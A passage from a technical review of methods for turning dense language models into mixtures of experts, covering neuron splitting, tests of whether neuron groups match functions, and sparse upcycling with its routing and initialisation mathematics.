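| LLaMA-MoE | 49.4 | 50.3 | 54.0 | 26.4 | 25.8 | 41.2 |
| LLaMA-MoE v2 | 63.6 | 59.4 | 63.8 | 34.8 | 54.9 | 55.3 |
| EMoE | 72.5 | 64.5 | 58.6 | 35.8 | 60.8 | 58.4 |
| Pei and colleagues | 74.3 | 65.8 | 67.1 | 40.4 | 69.4 | 63.4 |

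Their method did best on every benchmark, but it lost 5.5 points on average while running three-quarters of the neurons. Its lead over EMoE was smaller on MMLU, where it scored 44.0% and EMoE scored 43.1%.

Accuracy falls quickly as more experts are skipped. In a version with 16 experts, Pei and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. It rose from 5.27 for the dense model to 5.78 with a quarter of the neurons skipped, 7.71 with half skipped and 12.73 with three-quarters skipped. They tested on WikiText-2, which they also used for calibration and fine-tuning, so accuracy may fall more on other text.

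The LLaMA-MoE scores in the table are close to guessing on four of the five benchmarks, but they come from a reimplementation by Pei and colleagues, not from the released model. Pei and colleagues reimplemented all the baselines and fine-tuned every converted model, including their own, on about 2,000 samples, or 4 million tokens. The LLaMA-MoE project used 200 billion tokens, about 50,000 times as many, and LLaMA-MoE v2 used 7 billion. The table is a fair test of how well each method works with very little training, but it doesn't show how well the finished LLaMA-MoE models perform. Zhao and colleagues tested the released LLaMA-MoE and got 77.9 on PIQA, almost the same as the table's score for the dense Llama-2-7B.

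### Whether a retrained model is still the original

The 200 billion tokens of retraining are a tenth of the 2 trillion used in Llama-2's original training. The near-chance scores in the table suggest that a random split leaves the model with little usable ability before retraining. Retraining may restore the original computations or teach the model new ones, and a benchmark score can't show which.

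Zhao and colleagues' own retrained models seem to differ a good deal from the originals. They split OLMo-7B into 64 experts, ran 16 of them on each token, and trained the result on 200 billion tokens. Its average over eight benchmarks was 58.9, close to the original's 60.5, but its strengths were quite different. Its MMLU score rose from 30.7 to 45.0, while its HellaSwag score fell from 77.1 to 61.2. The new training data probably accounts for part of this change, but the result is still a departure from the original model.

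Doing the same with Qwen2.5-7B, a much stronger model, lowered its MMLU score from 74.1 to 45.6. The two retrained models scored almost the same on MMLU, although their original dense models were more than 40 points apart.

The dense weights still helped as a starting point. Throughout the first 20 billion tokens of training, a model that started from Zhao and colleagues' split had a lower training loss than one that started from random weights. But after this much retraining, the result is better described as a new model with inherited weights than as a modular version of the old one.

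### Learning the groups and the router together

Bamba and colleagues keep the dense weights frozen while they learn the groups, so any difference from the dense model before further fine-tuning must come from skipped experts.

In this method, the router is a single matrix that gives each expert a score. A small change in the scores usually leaves the selected experts the same, so the selection provides no gradient for training the router. The method therefore runs the selected experts when computing the output but calculates gradients as if the selection were a set of smooth probabilities. Most of the training signal comes from the KL divergence between the dense model's next-token probabilities and the converted model's, so the router learns from how its choices affect the final predictions, without predicting activations. A smaller penalty encourages even use of the experts.

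In Bamba and colleagues' main experiments, "25% sparsity" means that a quarter of the experts run, whereas Pei and colleagues use it to mean that a quarter of the neurons don't run.

With a quarter of the experts running, Llama-2-7B uses 3.49 billion of its 6.74 billion parameters on each token. Averaged over six benchmarks, the dense model scored 76.6, Bamba and colleagues' conversion scored 61.5, and Pei and colleagues' method scored 44.5. Fine-tuning on 1.2 billion tokens raised Bamba and colleagues' score to 66.6 and Pei and colleagues' to 51.7.

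Bamba and colleagues summarise their results as keeping 90% of the dense model's performance with half the parameters active. The closest match is Llama-3-8B, which kept 89% with 47% of its parameters active, but only after fine-tuning on 7 billion tokens. Without fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B kept 90% with 62% of its parameters active, and Llama-2-7B kept 80% with 52%. These percentages overstate how much performance was kept, because guessing would average about 37.5 on the six benchmarks. If we count only the points above guessing, Qwen2.5-7B kept about 81%.

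The number of running experts can change after training. Bamba and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B with a quarter of the experts running, then varied the number afterward. Its average score on five benchmarks was 55.6 with a quarter running, 67.0 with half and 71.8 with 70%. With a tenth running, it was 39.1, only a few points better than guessing.

They also compared the vectors just before the output layer in the converted and dense models. They fine-tuned their own conversion of Qwen2.5-7B and Pei and colleagues' conversion in the same way, with two of eight experts running. The cosine similarity to the dense model's vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, was 0.84 for their method and 0.55 for Pei and colleagues'. The two conversions' benchmark averages differed by only 3.6 points in the same configuration.

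Methods like these resemble pruning, but they skip different parts of the network for different inputs instead of removing parts permanently. Zhao and colleagues call this dynamic structural pruning and include ToMoE (Gao, Hua and colleagues, 2025) in the category. Keeping all the weights available should help, but only if the router selects well among them. On Llama-2-7B, with roughly the same number of active parameters, the permanent pruning method DISP-LLM averaged 57.4, compared with 61.5 for Bamba and colleagues' method and 44.5 for Pei and colleagues' method.

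### How much faster the models run

Skipping experts cuts the running time by less than the share of neurons skipped, because attention still runs in full. Zhang and colleagues measured speedups of 1.43 times on a CPU and 1.15 times on a GPU when half of T5-Large's feed-forward neurons ran, and 2.28 and 1.47 times when an eighth ran. The GPU gained less because some of the operations in a mixture of experts are hard to run in parallel.

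Skipping a quarter of the feed-forward neurons in Llama-2-7B reduced total computation by 16.6%, because the feed-forward layers account for about two-thirds of the model. In Pei and colleagues' test, output rose 15%, from 45.9 to 52.7 tokens per second. On the larger Qwen-2.5-72B, the speedup ranged from 1.02 to 1.17 times, depending on the expert configuration, the length of the text and whether memory or computation was the bottleneck.

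Using many small experts doesn't have to slow a model down. Bamba and colleagues found that speed stayed about the same between 8 and 148 experts per layer when the number of active neurons was constant. They used software that combines the experts' calculations into a few large matrix multiplications. Splitting a model into experts doesn't reduce its total size, however, because the next token may need any of them.

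## Whether the neuron groups correspond to functions

Grouping neurons that fire together makes routing easier, but the groups only help someone understand the network if each one also does a recognisable job. Papers on splitting often treat firing together and sharing a function as the same property. *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Huang and Fu, 2023), which introduced the EMoE method, defines modularity as the co-activation of neurons. Pei and colleagues present their division into shared and routed experts as evidence of functional specialisation, although they computed the division from activations alone.

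### Firing together and doing one job

Suppose a model answers many questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" One neuron might respond to places in Texas and another to requests for a capital. They would often fire together on these questions, but they do different things. Removing the first might make the model name the capital of the wrong state, while removing the second might make it answer "Texas".

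A co-activation method can also fail to group neurons that do the same job. Two neurons might both push the model towards plural verbs, one in short sentences and the other in long ones. Because they rarely fire together, the method would have no basis for grouping them.

Activations alone can't establish what a group of neurons does. A stronger test is to disable the group and see whether only one ability gets worse.

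### Scoring neurons on 576 small tasks

*Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of split experts. Zhang, who also led the work on MoEfication, and colleagues used that method to divide each feed-forward layer in T5's encoder into 16 experts. They ran every expert on every token, which left the model's output unchanged and ruled out router errors. They left out the decoder because their tests didn't involve generating text. For comparison, they included Switch Transformer, a model similar to T5 that has 16 experts in every second layer from the start of training.

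They defined 576 sub-functions, each of which is a yes-or-no classification:

- **Semantic (529):** telling apart two senses of a word, with 100 example sentences for each sense.
- **Knowledge (39):** telling true facts from false ones. Each sub-function covers one type of relation and has 400 examples. The false facts come from replacing one of the two things in a true fact at random.
- **Task (8):** classifications from standard language benchmarks, such as whether a review is positive.

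Zhang and colleagues chose these categories in advance and acknowledge that they overlap. A network may divide its computation in ways that none of the categories captures.

A neuron's predictivity measures how well its activation alone separates the "yes" examples from the "no" examples. Zhang and colleagues ranked the examples from highest to lowest by the neuron's highest activation on any of their tokens. At each "yes" example, they computed the share of "yes" examples in the ranking so far. The average of these shares is the average precision. If the ranking is yes, no, yes, no, the shares are 1 and 2/3, so the average precision is 0.83. Some neurons fire on the "no" examples instead, so they repeated the calculation with the activations' signs flipped and kept the higher score. A useless neuron scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

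The best neurons in the trained models scored much higher than those in untrained copies. Zhang and colleagues then took the top 1% of neurons in each layer for every sub-function. In the untrained models, any two sub-functions shared about 1% of their top neurons, as expected by chance. In the trained models, sub-functions shared more of their top neurons, especially with others of the same type. But some neurons scored highly for both knowledge and task sub-functions, so the specialisation was only partial.

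### How much the grouping adds

Next, Zhang and colleagues checked whether the top neurons were concentrated in particular experts. For each type of function, they counted each expert's top neurons for every sub-function and added up the counts. If neurons were assigned to experts at random, the count for one sub-function would follow a hypergeometric distribution. They called an expert "functional" if random assignment would produce a total that high less than once in a thousand times.

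The table shows the proportion of experts that passed this test.

| Model and grouping | Semantic | Knowledge | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained T5, random groups | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Trained T5, random groups | 0.252 | 0.061 | 0.007 |
| Trained T5, MoEfication groups | 0.338 | 0.214 | 0.120 |
| Trained Switch Transformer, random groups | 0.226 | 0.052 | 0.003 |
| Trained Switch Transformer, its own experts | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.219 |

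The fair baseline for the split T5 is a random grouping of the same trained model's neurons. Out of 16 experts, MoEfication produced an average of 5.4 semantic experts, compared with 4.0 for random grouping. It produced 3.4 knowledge experts compared with 1.0, and 1.9 task experts compared with 0.1. MoEfication's grouping therefore adds little on the semantic measure and much more on the other two.

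A quarter of the random groups pass a test that only one in a thousand should pass by chance, because the test treats the sub-functions as independent. In a trained model, the same neurons are often among the best for many sub-functions, so a random group that happens to receive several of these neurons gets a high count on many sub-functions at once.

The semantic test is especially easy to pass because it adds up so many counts. In a layer of 3,200 neurons with 16 experts and 32 top neurons for each sub-function, random placement would give each expert about 1,058 semantic hits on average, and an expert needs about 1,155 to pass, only 9% more. For the eight task sub-functions, random placement would give each expert 16 hits on average, and an expert needs about 30 to pass, nearly twice as many.

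Zhang and colleagues also tested each sub-function separately, which avoids this problem. Random groups then passed at a rate of 0.001, as expected by chance. The MoEfication groups passed at rates of 0.030 to 0.039, and Switch Transformer's own experts at 0.101 to 0.138. The concentration in the split T5 is therefore far above chance but patchy, with roughly one concentrated expert per layer for every two sub-functions, compared with about two for each sub-function in Switch Transformer.

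In the split T5, experts that passed the combined test held two to three times as many top neurons as they would if those neurons were spread evenly. The published figures for random groups are much lower, at 0.2 to 1.2 times, but they aren't directly comparable because Zhang and colleagues entered a zero wherever there were no functional experts, which pulls down the random averages.

Sixteen experts per layer is also a much coarser division than the original MoEfication experiments used, and the concentration could be quite different with smaller experts.

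A more basic problem is that predictivity itself measures when a neuron fires, so two neurons that fire on the same sentences will get similar scores on every sub-function. A method that groups neurons by when they fire should therefore produce some concentration even if the grouped neurons don't perform the same function.

### Disturbing whole experts

Zhang and colleagues also disrupted experts in the last four layers of T5's encoder, where the neurons were best at the task sub-functions. They divided each layer into 96 experts instead of 16, ranked the experts by their combined predictivity on four datasets, and added random noise to the activations of the highest-ranked ones. They then measured accuracy on the same four datasets and on five others.

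Disturbing 10% of the experts in these layers, or about 3% of all experts in the model, cut average accuracy by nearly 30%, which left the model close to random guessing.

They compared this with disturbing the same number of individual neurons, chosen either at random or for having the highest predictivity across the whole layer. Disturbing whole experts did more damage than disturbing the most predictive individual neurons, but only when more than 6% of the neurons were disturbed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the neurons in an expert cooperate, so a highly predictive neuron can't function well without the others.

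This is better evidence than the clustering because it shows that the experts matter to the model's behaviour. But it doesn't show that each expert has its own function, because the noise also damaged performance on the five datasets that played no part in choosing the experts. Disturbing a group of neurons that every task depends on would produce the same result. Showing specialisation would require disturbing the experts for one function and finding that other functions still work.

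The corresponding experiment on Switch Transformer came closer to this but found only a small effect. Zhang and colleagues restricted the router in the last four layers to experts that were functional for a given task, or to an equal number that weren't, and then fine-tuned the model on 128 examples. Average accuracy over seven tasks was 74.5 with the functional experts, 72.8 with the non-functional ones, and 73.2 for the unrestricted model. The 1.7-point gap is modest, given that results on most individual tasks varied by one to four points between runs.

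### Experts settle before neurons

To find out when the groups form, Zhang and colleagues trained T5 and Switch Transformer from scratch for 200,000 steps and saved a copy every 5,000 steps. They split the final T5 into experts and applied the same grouping to every earlier copy. For each sub-function, they ranked the experts by predictivity and measured how well the ranking in one copy matched that in the next.

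The correlation between successive expert rankings reached 0.9 after about 15% of training, while the rankings of individual neurons took until about 75% of training to stabilise. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a coarse-to-fine process, in which each group's function forms first and the details within the group develop later.

Part of the difference is expected, because an expert's score is an average over many neurons, and averages fluctuate less than individual scores. But the scores of random groups are also averages, and they stabilised noticeably later than the experts' scores. This is good evidence that the MoEfication groups follow some real structure in the network, even if it doesn't match human categories very well.

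### Evidence from newer models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated these tests on split experts in a current language model. Zhang and colleagues tested only ReLU models. Zhao and colleagues report task-specific clusters in newer models, but their evidence is again that the neurons are active on particular tasks.

Qiu and colleagues had earlier found that one expert in their split model was often active on all eight tasks, while another was often active on two tasks and hardly active on two others. When they fine-tuned BERT-Large with only some of the experts running, clustered experts raised the average score by 0.7 points over ordinary fine-tuning. In a related test, random experts lowered it by 0.1 points. The benefit remained after they merged the experts back into an ordinary layer, so it came from which neurons they had left out during training. Gains of this size suggest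 that the clusters aren't arbitrary, but they are little evidence of what any cluster does.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models*, grouped the neurons of Qwen2.5 models across all layers at once. Their algorithm groups neurons and texts jointly, so that each module's neurons are strongly active on one set of texts. With 20 modules, the modules' average activations predicted a text's category, such as mathematics or translation, about 82% of the time. K-means clustering reached 78% to 80%, so the more elaborate method added little with this number of modules. Their main experiments didn't switch any modules off or compare them with random groups, so they show which neurons are active together on a topic but not what the neurons contribute.

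Other researchers have switched off neurons in newer models, but without using groups from a splitting method. In *Configurable Foundation Models*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) scored the neurons of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on seven functions, including coding and translation. For each function, they then switched off the 5% of neurons that scored highest. This usually harmed that function more than the others. But switching off Llama's knowledge neurons or Mistral's translation neurons harmed every function, perhaps because the selection included neurons that are active on most inputs. Xiao and colleagues left clustering neurons into groups to future work.

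The strongest recent evidence comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. To estimate how much each neuron contributes to getting the answer right, the researchers multiplied the difference in the neuron's activation between the two problems by a measure of how strongly the model's answer depended on that neuron.

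The researchers compared the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. The overlap averaged 12.9% for two tasks in the same area and 3.0% for tasks in different areas. They then replaced the activations of one task's top neurons with those from an alternative problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same area and 2.5% on tasks in different areas. Language neurons were the most selective. Replacing their activations lowered accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% on tasks in other areas.

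Han and colleagues therefore provide the evidence missing from the T5 experiment, since disabling a set of neurons harmed one kind of ability and largely spared the rest. But they chose the neurons for their effects, so the result doesn't show that a splitting method would find the same sets. Experts are also much larger than these sets. In Llama-2-7B, 0.1% of the neurons would be about 11 per layer, while the splits described earlier have 128 or 1,376 neurons per expert. Even if all 11 fell into the same expert, most of its other neurons would be there for different reasons.

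Their method may also underestimate how many neurons a task needs. A neuron that detects addition problems would be equally active on 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, so it would get a score of zero even if the model couldn't add without it.

### Single neurons as the unit

If neurons are already usable units, someone trying to understand a model may not need experts. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue for this by looking for circuits, the small sets of components responsible for a particular behaviour.

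Arora and colleagues mainly tested subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model should continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". They scored each neuron by how much it contributed to the preference for the correct verb, using a method similar to Han and colleagues'. To make the scores more reliable, they treated the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed multipliers when computing gradients.

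SwiGLU layers needed an extra correction. With the Swish part held fixed, a neuron's activation is

a(x) = s (u·x)(w·x)

where s is the fixed multiplier. Because x appears twice, multiplying the gradient by the input gives 2a(x) instead of a(x), which would double a neuron's apparent contribution. Arora and colleagues therefore halve the gradient at each of these products.

They kept the highest-scoring neurons and fixed all the others at their average activations. If m is the model's preference for the correct verb, the faithfulness of a circuit C is

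[m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(full model) − m(∅)]

where ∅ means that every neuron is fixed at its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the full model's preference. They also ran the reverse test, fixing only the circuit's neurons, which should bring the score down to 0 if the circuit contains everything that matters.

About 100 of the model's around 460,000 neurons were enough to control its choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both tests. These circuits were about as small as those built from sparse autoencoder features, and about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the individual numbers in the feed-forward layers' output vectors, which earlier studies had used as their "neurons". Each of those numbers mixes contributions from the whole layer, so the earlier comparisons had made neurons look less useful than they are.

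Arora and colleagues also traced the question about Dallas. Their method found 257 important neurons. They picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's strength altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of another state. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

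These results count against the claim that neurons mean little outside their expert, although a circuit of 200 neurons still involves many neurons working together. Arora and colleagues say that their circuits contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that the field needs principled ways to cluster them. The experts from splitting are unlikely to meet this need as they stand, because each lies within a single layer. The four "say a capital" neurons are in layers 17, 21 and 23, so no single expert could contain them all.

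## Copying a dense layer into several experts

Unlike splitting, sparse upcycling makes every expert a complete copy of the layer and relies on further training to make the copies different. People usually do this to turn a dense model they have already paid for into a more capable one, so most of the evidence is about capability and cost.

### The procedure

Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Upcycling*, introduced the method for T5 language models and for Vision Transformers, which process images. It has five steps:

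1. Choose which feed-forward layers of a trained dense model to convert. Komatsuzaki and colleagues usually chose half of them.
2. Replace each chosen layer with a mixture-of-experts layer in which every expert is an exact copy of the original layer. They used 32 experts.
3. Add a router to each new layer. The dense model has no router to copy, so its weights start out random.
4. Copy everything else unchanged, including attention and the remaining feed-forward layers.
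5. Continue training the whole model, with the same batch size and learning-rate schedule as before.

The upcycled model is much larger than the original. Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, count the weights in models built like Llama 2. With vectors of width d, each block has about 4d² weights in attention and 12d² in its SwiGLU feed-forward layer, or 16d² in total. Eight copies of every feed-forward layer raise the total to 100d², about six times as many. If two copies run on each token, the model uses 28d² weights per block, 1.75 times as many as the dense model. Unlike splitting, upcycling with full-size copies never reduces the computation for each token, which stays about the same if one copy runs and rises if more do.

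### Why the copies change nothing at first

Papers often call the router's weight for an expert, gᵢ, a gate. If every expert is a copy of the same layer, the output is

y = Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(x) = Σᵢ gᵢ FFN(x) = FFN(x) · Σᵢ gᵢ

When the gates of the running experts sum to one, the output is exactly FFN(x) whichever experts the router picks, even if the router is random.

In *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts*, He, Khattar and colleagues (2024) explain that whether the gates sum to one depends on whether the router picks experts before or after applying a softmax, a function that turns scores into positive gates that sum to one. If the router picks the top experts first and applies the softmax only to their scores, their gates sum to one. If it applies the softmax to all the experts' scores and then picks, the chosen experts' gates sum to less than one. With eight experts and roughly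 equal scores, each gate is about 1/8, so two running experts together produce only about a quarter of the original output.

Picking the experts before applying the softmax also has drawbacks. If only one expert runs, its gate is always 1, so training can't adjust the router through it. The gates also don't reflect how the chosen experts' scores compare with the rest. In experiments by He and colleagues, applying the softmax first and enlarging the experts' weights to make up for the smaller gates consistently produced better models.

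Komatsuzaki and colleagues' models lost quality at conversion, and they lost more when there were more experts or more converted layers. Their gates didn't generally sum to one. In most of their layers, each expert also picked a fixed number of tokens, so some tokens got no expert. Making each token's gates sum to one helped the vision models but hurt the language models after training, so starting with exactly the dense model's outputs doesn't always give the best performance.

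When the experts start as exact copies of the dense layer, the model is not yet modular, because swapping any two of them would not change its output.

Just after copying, the experts are identical. If the gates sum to one, a small change in the router's scores only moves weight between identical copies, so the predictions don't change and the prediction loss gives the router no gradient. The experts start to differ because the random router sends them different tokens, which produce different updates. The choice of expert then affects the predictions, and the router can learn from the loss. Because the initial division of tokens is arbitrary, two conversions of the same dense model with different random routers may end up with quite different experts.

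Further training doesn't guarantee that the copies will move far apart. When He et al. continued training an upcycled 2-billion-parameter model at the low learning rate on which its original training had ended, the cosine similarity between the experts' weights and the original layer's weights stayed close to 1. Raising the learning rate to around its original peak reduced the similarity to between 0.6 and 0.7 and led to a lower final loss. These figures compare each expert with the original layer, not with the other experts, so they don't directly measure specialisation.

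In their paper on Alibaba's multilingual *Marco-MoE* models, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that initially identical experts struggle to specialise at all. Like several other groups, they alter the copies before training.

### Two halves, copied twice

Recent mixtures of experts often use many small experts instead of a few large ones. Upcycling a dense model into this form combines splitting with copying, and the original function is harder to preserve.

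In the smallest example, we split a layer's neurons into two halves, A and B, so that FFN(x) = A(x) + B(x). We then copy each half to get four experts, A₁, A₂, B₁ and B₂, and run two of them on each token. The layer still computes the original function if the router picks one A and one B. But if it picks A₁ and A₂, the layer counts half of the neurons twice and leaves out the rest.

A random router would make this mistake one time in three, because only four of the six possible pairs contain one A and one B. Smaller pieces make the mistake much more likely. He and colleagues describe cutting a layer into eight pieces and copying each piece eight times, with eight of the 64 experts running on each token. A random choice of eight contains one copy of every piece less than 0.4% of the time. When they tried this kind of conversion without correction, the loss started very high and never returned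 to its original level.

Their solution, called virtual group initialisation, is to give experts matching router weights. The router computes each expert's score by multiplying the token's vector by a weight vector for that expert. In the four-expert example, A₁ and B₁ share one weight vector, and A₂ and B₂ share another:

score(A₁) = score(B₁) = s
score(A₂) = score(B₂) = t

If s is larger than t, the top two experts are A₁ and B₁. If t is larger, they are A₂ and B₂. The router therefore picks one A and one B unless s and t are equal.

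The gates still need correcting. Suppose the router picks first and then applies the softmax to the two chosen scores. These scores are equal, so each gate is 1/2, and the layer outputs

½A(x) + ½B(x) = ½FFN(x)

Doubling the experts' outputs recovers the dense layer exactly for every input. In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) use the same correction in models trained from scratch. They multiply the gates by the number of running experts, so the average gate is 1, as in a dense layer cut into pieces.

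If the softmax runs over all four experts instead, the gates depend on the input. When s is larger than t, A₁ and B₁ each have the gate

eˢ / (2eˢ + 2eᵗ) = 1 / [2(1 + e^−(s−t))]

The factor needed to recover the dense layer is one divided by this gate, which equals 2(1 + e^−(s−t)). It is 4 when the two scores are nearly equal and approaches 2 as the difference between them grows.

| Difference between s and t | Gate of each running expert | Factor needed | Output with a fixed factor of 4, relative to the dense layer |
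|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (nearly equal) | 0.25 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 2.74 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 2.27 | 1.76 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 2.04 | 1.96 |

No single factor is right for every token. The fixed factor of 4 in this example follows from the assumption by He and colleagues that the router's probabilities are about equal at the start. The output is therefore close to the dense layer's only when s and t are close. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) presents the same four-expert example with the softmax over all the experts, and describes the output as the same as the dense model's. However, the matching router weights ensure only that the right halves run, so the output can still have the wrong scale.

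Small initial router weights keep the scores close together and so reduce the error. Jiang and colleagues set these weights to exactly zero, which makes all the gates equal. But every expert then has the same score, so the software's tie-breaking rule determines which experts are chosen, and the scores no longer guarantee a complete set of pieces.

The way the factor is applied to the weights can add another error. He and colleagues' larger model uses the square of ReLU as its activation function, so multiplying both the reading and the writing weights by c multiplies the output by c³, because the activation squares the c from the reading weights. They therefore multiply the weights by the cube root of the factor, which is about 1.59 for a factor of 4. In a SwiGLU layer this correction is only approximate, since multiplying the input to Swish by c doesn't multiply its output by exactly c.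 Applying the whole factor to the writing weights alone would avoid the problem, but this trained less well in He and colleagues' tests.

These guarantees apply only at the start. In the version with a gate of 1/2 each, raising the score of A₁ slightly would give more weight to A(x) and less to B(x). Because these are different functions, such a shift can lower the loss, so the first update can give A₁ and B₁ different router weights. After that, the router is no longer guaranteed to pick one A and one B. Other combinations may become useful through training, but the layer is then no longer the original one with interchangeable parts.

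### What upcycling costs and what it gains

Someone with a trained dense model and a budget for more training could also keep training the dense model, or train a new mixture of experts from random initial weights.

Komatsuzaki and colleagues found that upcycling worked better than further dense training. Their upcycled T5-Base and T5-Large scored 1.5 to 2 points higher than their dense counterparts on SuperGLUE, a set of language understanding tasks, after extra training that used about half as much compute as the original training. After only a little extra training, the upcycled and dense models hardly differed. In a vision model, raising accuracy on an image classification test by one point took 13% extra training time with upcycling and 58% without it.

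Ethan He and colleagues found a similar benefit in a larger model. They took Nemotron-4 15B, which had already trained on 8 trillion tokens, and trained a dense version and an upcycled version on the same additional trillion tokens. The dense version scored 65.3% on MMLU, and the upcycled version scored 67.6%.

In *DivMoE*, Lou, Yang and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result for plain copying. They upcycled two small models, trained them on 500 billion tokens, and compared them with a dense baseline trained on the same data for slightly longer. Their own method builds the experts from four dense models that they first specialised in different subjects. The table shows average scores on 15 benchmarks.

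| Model | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Original dense model | 53.0 | 38.1 |
| Dense model after further training | 53.4 | 38.5 |
| Plain upcycling | 45.7 | 35.9 |
| He and colleagues' method | 51.1 | 38.7 |
| DivMoE | 55.6 | 40.8 |

Plain upcycling did worse than further dense training, and worse than leaving the model unchanged, but the conversion itself seems to have damaged the model. In Lou and colleagues' record of the Qwen3 training runs, the plain upcycled model averages 15.0 before any training, and the version made with He and colleagues' method averages 20.0. A conversion that preserved the function would have started at 53.0. This initial loss could account for much of the final gap. The published figures also conflict, because a model trained from scratch averages 35.5 after 150 billion tokens in one table and 22.2 after 500 billion in another. The dense baseline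 is the right comparison, but this experiment doesn't show that a function-preserving conversion would do worse than further dense training.

Whether upcycling beats training from scratch depends mostly on how long training continues. An upcycled model starts well ahead, but a model trained from scratch can catch up. Komatsuzaki and colleagues put this point at about 120% of the compute used for the original dense training. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, found that the model trained from scratch caught up much sooner. They upcycled OLMo-1B, a dense model trained on 2 trillion tokens, into a model with eight experts per layer, two of which run on each token. A model with the same design but random initial weights caught up after about 500 billion tokens and was pulling ahead by 600 billion.

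Muennighoff and colleagues give this as 25% of the dense model's compute, compared with the earlier 120%. The true share is higher because their figure is a ratio of tokens, and each token takes more computation when two full-size experts run, but it would still be far below 120%. They also used a different kind of transformer and assigned each token to its highest-scoring experts, whereas the T5 models mostly assigned each expert its highest-scoring tokens.

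Another likely reason is that OLMo-1B had trained for a very long time for its size. Liew and colleagues studied this effect by upcycling small dense models at different points in their training. If D₁ is the number of tokens used to train the dense model and D₂ the number used after upcycling, the loss L roughly follows

L = A · D₁^(−α₁) · D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

where A, E and the α's are positive constants. A larger D₁ lowers the loss at the start. But it also brings the exponent of D₂ closer to zero, so further training reduces the loss more slowly. Liew and colleagues suggest that copies of a heavily trained layer are already close to the best weights for a dense model, which makes it harder for them to diversify. Komatsuzaki and colleagues had found that the starting point made little difference in a vision model, but they were measuring the advantage over further dense training,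 not over a new mixture of experts.

Tao and colleagues, who work on the successors to OLMoE at the Allen Institute for AI, have decided against upcycling. One reason is that the upcycled model's head start in the OLMoE comparison lasted for about 500 billion tokens, and they plan to train for far longer. If the dense training comes out of the same token budget, it also uses tokens that could have trained the mixture of experts directly. An upcycled model also inherits the dense model's design. OLMo-1B, for example, lacked a normalisation step that makes training more stable. Tao and colleagues still think upcycling may make sense when a suitable dense model already exists and the further training will be short.

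Jiang and colleagues also did a long training run but reached a different conclusion. They upcycled Qwen3-0.6B into models with 8 and 17 billion parameters and trained them on about 5 trillion tokens. In a test on 100 billion tokens, upcycling made training considerably faster than starting from random weights. However, the test covered only about 2% as many tokens as the full run, and the OLMoE result suggests that a lead at this stage may not last.

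### When the goal is structure

Upcycling has less of an advantage when the goal is a more modular model, and not just a more capable one. It saves the most compute when further training is short, but short training gives the copies little time to diverge. By the time the experts have specialised, a model trained from scratch may have caught up. Its experts start with different weights, so they don't have to diverge first.

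Copying also does little to make the parts easier to interpret. Each full-size expert has as many neurons as the original layer, and there may be eight or 32 experts. Specialisation would have to make each expert much simpler than the original layer to make up for the extra neurons to interpret. Small experts are easier to interpret, especially if A and B are groups of neurons that fire together rather than arbitrary halves. The model would then start with whatever structure splitting can find, and copying would add capacity.

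He et al. found that some experts went unused without the usual penalty for uneven routing. Muennighoff et al. also needed this penalty, but suspect that it can keep experts from specialising in particular subjects. The experts in their model, OLMoE, still specialised to some extent.

In an upcycled model, every neuron in an expert starts as a copy of a known neuron in the dense layer, so researchers can compare the two and measure how much the copy has changed. This comparison could show what further training added, but not how the dense model divided up its computation, because the differences between the experts arose only after that model was trained.

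## Making copied experts differ while keeping the original behaviour

Upcycled experts are only useful if they come to do different things. Researchers can make the copies differ by changing their weights before training or by training them on different data. Either step can change what the model computes, so a good method must also preserve the original behaviour.

### Why copies stay alike

Training moves each expert's weights in the direction that reduces the loss on the tokens it processes. For one token x, the gradient for expert i's weights θᵢ is

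∂L/∂θᵢ = gᵢ(x) · (∂Eᵢ(x)/∂θᵢ)ᵀ · ∂L/∂y

where L is the loss, y is the layer's output and gᵢ is the expert's gate. The last factor is the same for every expert that runs on the token. If the experts are identical, so is the middle one. Two copies with gates of 0.6 and 0.4 therefore get gradients that point the same way, with one 1.5 times as long. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each update by the gradient's recent size, so a steady difference in length has little effect.

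The random router sends the copies different tokens, but each expert sees a mixture of many kinds of text, so their average gradients point in similar directions. The usual penalty for uneven routing doesn't make the experts differ either, because the router can satisfy it by spreading every kind of text evenly across them.

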